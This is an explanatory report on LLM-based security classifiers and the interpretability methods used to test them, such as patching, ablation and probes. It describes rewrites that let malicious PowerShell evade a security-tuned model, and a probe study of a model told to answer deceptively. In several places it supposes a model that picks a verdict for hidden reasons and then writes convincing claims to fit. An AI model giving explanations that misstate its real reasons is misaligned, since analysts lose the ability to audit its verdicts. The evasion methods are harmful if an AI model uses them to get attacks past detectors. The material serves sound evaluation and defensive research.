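*Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company CrowdStrike trained a model to reason about real alerts before labelling them. The researchers started with NVIDIA's open Nemotron-3-Nano-30B and used 388,336 Windows alerts that people had labelled. Each alert describes a program, the programs that launched it, how common they are and other details. After searching for a good prompt, the researchers trained the model on reasoning that led to correct labels. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded an answer only if its format and label were right.

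The classifier labelled 82.6% of test alerts correctly. Khanna and colleagues measured how many alerts it could label with high confidence, and compared it with a version of the same model trained to give only a label. In the table, *recall* is the share of all benign or malicious alerts labelled correctly with high confidence, and *precision* is the share of those high-confidence labels that were correct.

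| Label | Recall, label only | Recall, with reasoning | Precision, label only | Precision, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 21.8% | 64.8% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| Malicious | 34.7% | 53.0% | 98.3% | 98.9% |

The reasoning system gained 43 points on benign alerts but lost precision. The researchers had set the threshold to give 98% precision on earlier data, but the system reached only 90.8% in the test. For every 1,000 benign alerts, it would correctly close 648, and it would also wrongly close about 66 malicious alerts. The label-only version would correctly close 218 and wrongly close about 4. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, a summary of the research, describes the gains as coming "at the same high precision", which is wrong for benign alerts in the test.

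The system needs a second model to estimate its confidence. The classifier's reasoning normally states the conclusion before the classifier writes its label, so the label probability is close to 1 whether the verdict is right or wrong. Khanna and colleagues trained another copy of Nemotron, the *calibrator*, to read the alert, the reasoning and the label, and to estimate the probability that the label is correct. A copy without this training gave nearly the same confidence to every label, which reduced high-confidence recall for benign alerts to zero.

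For the same reason, the label probability is a poor test of whether a signal such as the sqlmap header matters to this kind of classifier. A better test is to generate the reasoning many times for each version of the request and compare how often the verdict is "malicious".

Good results from a reasoning model do not show that it used each item it cites. When Khanna and colleagues searched for a prompt using accuracy alone, the search produced a prompt with fixed cut-offs, such as answering "benign" whenever a prevalence score was at least 70. This prompt scored 87.5% on validation data. The researchers rejected the cut-offs as brittle and unhelpful to analysts, and used another model to favour prompts that encouraged reasoning about several fields. The finished classifier scored 87.7%, so a few numeric rules can be about as accurate as reasoning that discusses many signals.

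Some of the training reasoning also came from a model that already knew the correct label. Early attempts openly referred to the supplied answer, so the researchers kept only reasoning that another model judged to read like independent analysis. Training on this reasoning may well teach the classifier useful patterns, but it also teaches it to write convincing arguments for a known conclusion.

In one published example, the classifier dismisses an alert about PowerPoint, citing the program's normal launch sequence, how common it is and two scores of zero. CrowdStrike calls such reasoning "auditable", but checking these facts against the alert would not show whether one of the zero scores determined the verdict.

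### Agents that search for evidence

Some systems search an organisation's logs before reaching a verdict, so their reasoning can also influence what evidence they collect. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five such designs, all using OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1. The designs investigated 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack, and each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

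Empty searches often preceded these mistakes. ReAct, a design that uses each search result to choose its next step, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, but 30.3% when at least one search found something. The model may have treated the lack of results as evidence that the activity was harmless. Alerts with few related records could also be harder to judge, so a better test would give the model an empty result and a real one for the same alert.

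Having the model review its own draft verdict made its final verdicts less accurate. One design corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 right ones wrong, while another corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In the first design, 74 of the 95 changes occurred without any new records, so the extra reasoning did affect the verdicts.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides. It requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. The system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the earlier designs.

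The test is a weak measure of how well the agents used evidence, though. Two detection rules, both about web server errors, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. A program that flagged every alert from those two rules, without looking at any other evidence, would miss only 2.2% of the attack alerts and raise no false alarms. The researchers also designed the new system after studying failures on these same alerts, so it may do worse on others.

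### Calculating the verdict from stated claims

A developer can also make the verdict depend on the stated evidence by calculating it from that evidence. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, describes a system that does this for malware. A language model reads data about a program file and lists claims about it, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5. A fixed rule then adds up the claims:

score = Σ (category weight × severity multiplier)

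Suspicious use of system functions has a weight of 2.2, a network indicator 1.0, and a sign of harmlessness, such as a trusted signature, −1.5. Each weight is multiplied by a severity multiplier, which rises from 0.55 to 1.5. If the model reports suspicious functions at severity 4, a network address at severity 3 and a trusted signature at severity 3, the score is 2.2 × 1.25 + 1.0 × 1.0 − 1.5 × 1.0 = 2.25. For GLM-5.2, one of the six models Choi tested, a score below 3.025 means "benign". Without the signature, the score would be 3.75 and the label "suspicious".

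This guarantees that the claims determine the score, and anyone can see how much each claim contributed. Choi recalculated 9,456 stored verdicts and reproduced every one, including those from two models that were no longer available. MARS resembles the Core Rule Set in this respect, except that a language model supplies the matches.

The rule can't guarantee that the claims are true, and Choi did not have experts check them. It also can't guarantee that the model made them for the reasons given. A model could decide that a file is malicious because of its publisher's name, then list alarming claims with high severities to fit. The choice of rule also affects the verdict. MARS's default rule, which also uses confidence and some fixed detection rules, agreed with the simpler rule in Choi's experiment on only 49.5% of the stored records.

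Verdicts calculated this way were 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points less accurate than the same six models' direct labels. Hiding certain telltale fields reduced the share of malware detected by 29.2 points for the claim-based method and 10.0 points for direct labels.

Some of the accuracy of direct labels may come from superficial cues. A simple classifier that used only the type of processor a Windows file was built for averaged 86.9% across malicious and harmless files, because processor type differed so much between the two groups. Direct labels were still more accurate on average when Choi compared files of the same type, but product names and other clues remained available.

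Ananthula and Kumarappan tried a related restriction inside the model. In one design, the positions where the model writes its claim can draw on the explanation but not on the original input. This blocks the direct path from the input to the claim, but the model still has access to the input when it processes the explanation. Its internal activity at the explanation's words can therefore carry information that the words do not express.

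To find out why the model in a system like MARS made a claim, an experimenter still has to change the file, for example by replacing a suspicious network address, and see whether the claim or its severity changes.

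## What the model's internals show

Changing a request shows whether a signal affects the verdict, but not how the model processes that signal. When a model labels a rewritten attack benign, it may have failed to detect the evidence of an attack, or it may have detected the evidence but given more weight to something else. An experimenter with access to the model's parameters can distinguish these cases by recording and altering its *activations*, the numbers it calculates between reading the request and producing the label.

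### The parts of a model and three ways to test them

Most language models are *transformers*, which process text in a series of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running list of numbers called the *residual stream*, and every layer adds to it twice. The layer's *attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens, and then its *feed-forward* block transforms the information at each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give the stream after layer ℓ as

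*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ − 1) + attention output + feed-forward output

The model calculates its label probabilities from the residual stream after the last layer. Each part of the model adds to this stream, so one part can push the verdict towards "malicious" while another pushes it towards "benign".

Researchers use three main tests:

- *Activation patching* copies selected activations from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes.
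- *Head ablation* disables one or more attention heads, for example by setting their output to zero or to its average.
- A *linear probe* is a small separate classifier that predicts some property of the input from a weighted sum of the model's activations.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why patching is more precise than ablation. Ablating an attention head removes everything it carried, which might include the fact that the text is a web request. Patching between two nearly identical prompts changes only what differs between them.

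To trace how the user-agent on Gachara's card affects the verdict, an experimenter would run the model on the same injection with a browser's name in the header and save the activations. They would then run the original request, replace one attention head's output with its saved output, and measure the log-odds of "malicious". If the log-odds fall as far as they do when the header changes, that head carries the header's whole effect. The two user-agent names should have the same number of tokens so that the saved activations line up with the right positions.

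Copying activations from a harmless request into a malicious one tests whether the activations being replaced are necessary for the model's verdict, while copying in the other direction tests whether the copied activations are sufficient to produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the first test can miss redundant branches inside the model, and the second can miss branches that work only together. Removing one of two redundant signals from a request has the same limitation as the first test.

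Backup heads can also hide the effect of an ablated component. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these heads compensated for about 70% of the loss, so ablation would have shown only the remaining 30%. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against calling the route identified by a successful patch *the* mechanism, because other routes through the model may have the same effect.

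### A study of PowerShell classification

In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026), Fetterman of Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, applied these tests to a classifier that labels PowerShell scripts as malicious or benign. PowerShell is a language for administering Windows computers. Commands that download files or run text as code appear in many attacks, but administrators use them too.

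Fetterman compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model from Meta, with Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, which Cisco built by further training the base Llama 3.1 8B model on cybersecurity text and instructions. According to Cisco, this training covered security in general and did not specifically target PowerShell classification. Because Cisco started from the base model rather than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some of the differences between the two models could come from Meta's instruction training.

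The main experiment used 293 pairs of scripts. Each pair had one malicious and one benign script that shared a suspicious string, so the string alone could not show which script was malicious. Fetterman kept only pairs in which Foundation-Sec labelled both scripts correctly.

Foundation-Sec has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Patching a route through four of them, one in Layer 0 and three in Layer 12, reduced the average margin in favour of "malicious" by about 77%, from 4.71 to 1.10. If the margin is read as log-odds, the odds fell from about 111 to 1 to about 3 to 1. The verdict flipped in only 87 of the 293 pairs, so the route carried much of the evidence but usually did not determine the label alone.

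The size of the fall varied widely between commands. The margin fell by 4.84 in the DownloadFile family, which made up half the pairs, and by an average of 2.40 in the rest. No verdicts flipped in the smallest family, which had seven pairs. Fetterman doesn't report the effect of patching four randomly chosen heads, which would show how much of the fall was specific to this route.

Fetterman describes patching as copying activations from a malicious script into a benign one, which would test whether the route is sufficient. But the published figures are drops in the malicious margin, which fit copying in the opposite direction, from benign to malicious. By Heimersheim and Nanda's definitions, these drops would show that the route was necessary, not that it was sufficient. Disabling five heads in Layer 12 lowered the margin by 2.17, which also supports the claim that the route was necessary.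 Patching lowered the margin more, probably because it inserts activations from a benign script as well as removing evidence of malice.

Llama had much the same route as Foundation-Sec. Foundation-Sec's route begins at Layer 0 head 11, and that head also stood out in Llama in 14 of the 18 pairs that Fetterman examined first. Layer 12 was again the most influential later layer, but security training had changed which of its heads mattered most and concentrated the effect in fewer of them. On a subset of 74 pairs, patching the smallest route flipped 24 verdicts in Foundation-Sec and 11 in Llama. Fetterman concludes that Foundation-Sec inherited its detector from Llama and that security training reshaped it.

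### More accurate, but easier to evade

Fetterman then took malicious scripts that the model had labelled correctly and rewrote them without changing what they do. The rewrites included replacing a command with its alias, running it indirectly, reconstructing a command or string when the script runs, and changing capitalisation, which PowerShell ignores in command names. Fetterman checked the new versions with a parser or by hand and confirmed that details such as web addresses and arguments had not changed.

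| Class of rewrite | Variants | Missed by Foundation-Sec | Missed by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct changes to commands and strings | 44 | 6 | 0 |
| Commands and strings reconstructed at run time | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Changed capitalisation | 63 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 153 | 19 | 0 |

Foundation-Sec was easier to evade than Llama, but choosing between the models by their accuracy on ordinary scripts would have favoured it. It labelled all 148 scripts in the 74-pair subset correctly, while Llama mislabelled seven, for an accuracy of 95.3%. Foundation-Sec's advantage came from raising fewer false alarms on benign scripts.

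All 19 of Foundation-Sec's misses came from six techniques, which accounted for 26 of the 153 variants. It missed every variant of four of these techniques, but each of those had only four variants. The variants are too alike to count as separate tests, so the fairer comparison is by technique. Llama did better on all six techniques where the models' results differed. A split this one-sided would happen about 3% of the time if neither model were more fragile. This is fair evidence that these two models differ, but a poor basis for estimating how often real attackers would succeed.

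Changing the prompt reduced one kind of error but increased another. When Fetterman told Foundation-Sec to judge a script's overall purpose and not its individual parts, the model caught all four variants that used an alias for a download command, but its misses on a set of 43 capitalisation variants rose from 5 to 12.

### Evidence that survives but does not decide the verdict

Fetterman's internal tests suggest that Foundation-Sec still recognised the command in the alias variants it missed. The Layer 12 heads carried evidence of malice, but the feed-forward blocks had added an opposing signal, and by Layer 13 the total favoured "benign". The same happened when a rewrite reconstructed a command at run time. In Llama, the total at that point still favoured "malicious".

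Fetterman calls this a reversal, and Cisco attributes it to later parts of the network. The opposing signal came from the feed-forward blocks of Layers 0 to 12 together, and no single block accounted for it. Only the last of those blocks comes after the Layer 12 heads, so the earlier ones cannot have acted on those heads' output. The blocks therefore seem mostly to have outweighed the evidence rather than inverted it.

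The choice of repair depends on whether the model detects the attack. If it doesn't, its developers might need to teach it what the unfamiliar wording means. If it does, but other computations outweigh the evidence, they need to find out what training taught the model to treat as reassuring. The finding rests on a handful of missed variants in one model.

A written explanation could be wrong in a similar way. Foundation-Sec might label a script benign and state in its explanation that nothing was suspicious, even though its heads had carried evidence to the contrary. Fetterman did not collect explanations, so it is unknown whether this happens.

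### The indicator-token sign test

Fetterman also proposes the *indicator-token sign test* to find risky commands before writing any variants. The test neutralises a suspicious keyword in ordinary malicious scripts and measures how the malicious score changes. Fetterman did this by replacing the numbers that represent the keyword's tokens with the average for the model's whole vocabulary. The keyword is a *driver*, which pushed the verdict towards malicious, if the score falls, and a *suppressor* if it rises.

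For Invoke-WebRequest, a command that fetches data from the web, neutralising the name lowered Llama's score by an average of 1.60, dividing its odds by about five, but raised Foundation-Sec's by 1.13, multiplying its odds by about three. No other family showed such a clear contrast. Fetterman's explanation is that Foundation-Sec had learned to judge these scripts by their addresses, arguments and other context, so the command's name now lowered its score instead of raising it. Foundation-Sec also missed all four alias variants in this family.

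The test is promising but less conclusive than that match suggests. Foundation-Sec's score rose for 14 of the 19 scripts in the family (73.7%). If each script's score were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The other 15 misses were in families the test had not singled out.

The sign of the change also doesn't predict how rewriting the command will affect the verdict. If the full command name suppresses the malicious score, replacing it with an alias should make the attack easier to detect, but Foundation-Sec missed the aliased version. Fetterman suggests that the alias also disrupted the model's use of the surrounding context, and that this outweighed the effect of removing the full name. The sign test therefore shows where to look for weaknesses, but only testing real variants can confirm them.

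### Applying the sign test to a user-agent

The same comparison could show how training changed the role of `sqlmap` in Gachara's classifier. The experimenter would collect many injections with `sqlmap` in the header and give each one to both the classifier and Qwen2.5-3B, the model Gachara built it from. They would measure each model's log-odds for "malicious" against "benign", then replace `sqlmap` with something neutral and measure again. Both models need the same prompt. Using log-odds means the test doesn't depend on Qwen2.5-3B following the answer format without Gachara's training.

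| Change in Qwen's score | Change in the classifier's score | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Both models treat the name as evidence of an attack |
| Little change | Falls | Training taught the classifier to rely on the name |
| Falls | Little change | Training removed most of the name's effect |
| Falls | Rises | The name now counts against a malicious verdict |

The last result could happen if many of the sqlmap requests in the training data came from authorised tests and were labelled "benign". The classifier's statement that the user-agent was "further confirming malicious intent" would then be the opposite of the truth, and an attacker could lower the score by adding the tool's name.

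An ordinary browser's name would again be a more natural replacement for the scanner's name than Fetterman's vocabulary average, and using it requires only the model's label probabilities, not access to its internals. The experimenter should repeat the test with other scanners' names, because Fetterman recommends the method for ranking groups of inputs, not for predicting the verdict on a single input.

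### Why finding a signal does not show that the model uses it

Probes take little compute to train and are often accurate, but an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects. Suppose a probe can tell from the classifier's activations whether the header names sqlmap. The header is part of the input, so the activations will almost certainly contain traces of it, even if no later computation uses them. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models encode properties incidentally. In its experiments, probes could recover a property with better-than-chance accuracy even when that property was random noise unrelated to the model's task.

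In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) trained probes on five open models of 7 to 33 billion parameters and tested them on 147 real vulnerabilities of types absent from the training data. The probes scored the vulnerable function above its repaired version in 61% to 67% of cases, where chance is 50%. The models' written verdicts were the same for both versions in 72% to 97% of cases. The models' activations contained some information about the flaw, but it rarely affected what they wrote, so a probe's success on these models would be a poor guide to the reasons for their verdicts.

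Keywords can also mislead probes. *False Sense of Security* reports that probes for malicious prompts were over 98% accurate on familiar data, but a simple statistical classifier based on short word sequences also scored between 84% and 100%. The researchers then made the malicious prompts harmless while keeping their structure, for example by asking how to make bread instead of a bomb. The probes classified most of the new prompts as malicious. They also misclassified 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

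Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a probe with one trained on random labels, to check that it has not simply memorised its data, and treating its result as a hypothesis. To test the hypothesis, an experimenter can remove the probe's signal and see whether the verdict changes. If *w* is the list of weights that the probe uses and *h* the model's activations, the altered activations are

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w* / |*w*|²) *w*

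This subtracts the part of *h* that the probe measures. If the verdict changes, the model was probably using something in that part. If it does not, the model may still have a copy of the information elsewhere.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a probe reads with what a model uses. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and studied a probe for truthfulness. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 16 features in each ranking had only 2 in common.

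Tiwari and colleagues then removed 16 features at a time. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. Removing 54 shared features changed 27%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap was smaller, with 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The probe-only features still had more effect than random ones, so a probe's weights are a clue to what the model uses, though an unreliable one.

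Fetterman also used a probe, and its high scores need similarly careful interpretation. The probe used Llama's residual stream just before Layer 13 to predict how much each of four Layer 12 heads contributed to the malicious signal, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.87. Those heads add their output directly to that stream, so a probe should recover much of it. When Fetterman used Llama's activations to predict how strongly Foundation-Sec's verdicts depended on Foundation-Sec's Layer 12 heads, the correlation was only 0.41, which accounts for about 17% of the variation.

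Attention patterns are also weak evidence of what drives a verdict, because attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance, as Barez and colleagues point out. Bobe and colleagues compared ordinary emails with copies that contained one added phishing cue, such as a suspicious link. Some of their model's attention heads responded to particular cues, and they concluded that these heads had learned the structure of phishing tactics and were not just detecting keywords. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) examined heads in a model that looks for vulnerable code and found that the most distinctive ones focused more sharply on safe code, apparently on features such as boundary checks. If so, the model might call a function vulnerable because it found no sign of safety, then write an explanation that points to a particular line. Disabling or patching the heads would be a better test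 of both papers' claims.

### Testing a written explanation from the inside

Internal tests of a verdict, like those in the PowerShell study, do not establish whether a written explanation is faithful, and reading the explanation may not either. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that if an explanation omits a known cause, its text cannot show whether the model ignored that cause when explaining or used it without mentioning it.

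*Introspective Coupling* (2026) studied models that answered multiple-choice questions containing hints and also explained their behavior. The researchers patched activations in the part of the prompt shared by the two tasks, then measured the effects on the answers and the explanations. In a model trained to explain itself, the two effects correlated at 0.89, which suggests that its answers and explanations relied on many of the same activations. The correlation was 0.53 in a comparison model.

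A similar experiment could test the sentence about sqlmap. The experimenter would replace the activations at the user-agent header with those from a browser request, then measure the change in the log-odds of "malicious" and in the probability that the explanation names sqlmap as a reason. If patching some layers changes the explanation but not the verdict, the model is using the header to write its explanation and not to choose its verdict.

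Such experiments require *open weights*, meaning parameters that anyone can download. Gachara's classifier and both models in the PowerShell study have them. Wiryadi notes that the most widely used coding agents do not, so their customers cannot inspect them this way. Customers could study an open model running on the same alerts, but its internals would not show how the closed model reached its verdicts. Fetterman's results cover only two open models with 8 billion parameters each, and larger ones may spread the same evidence across more heads.
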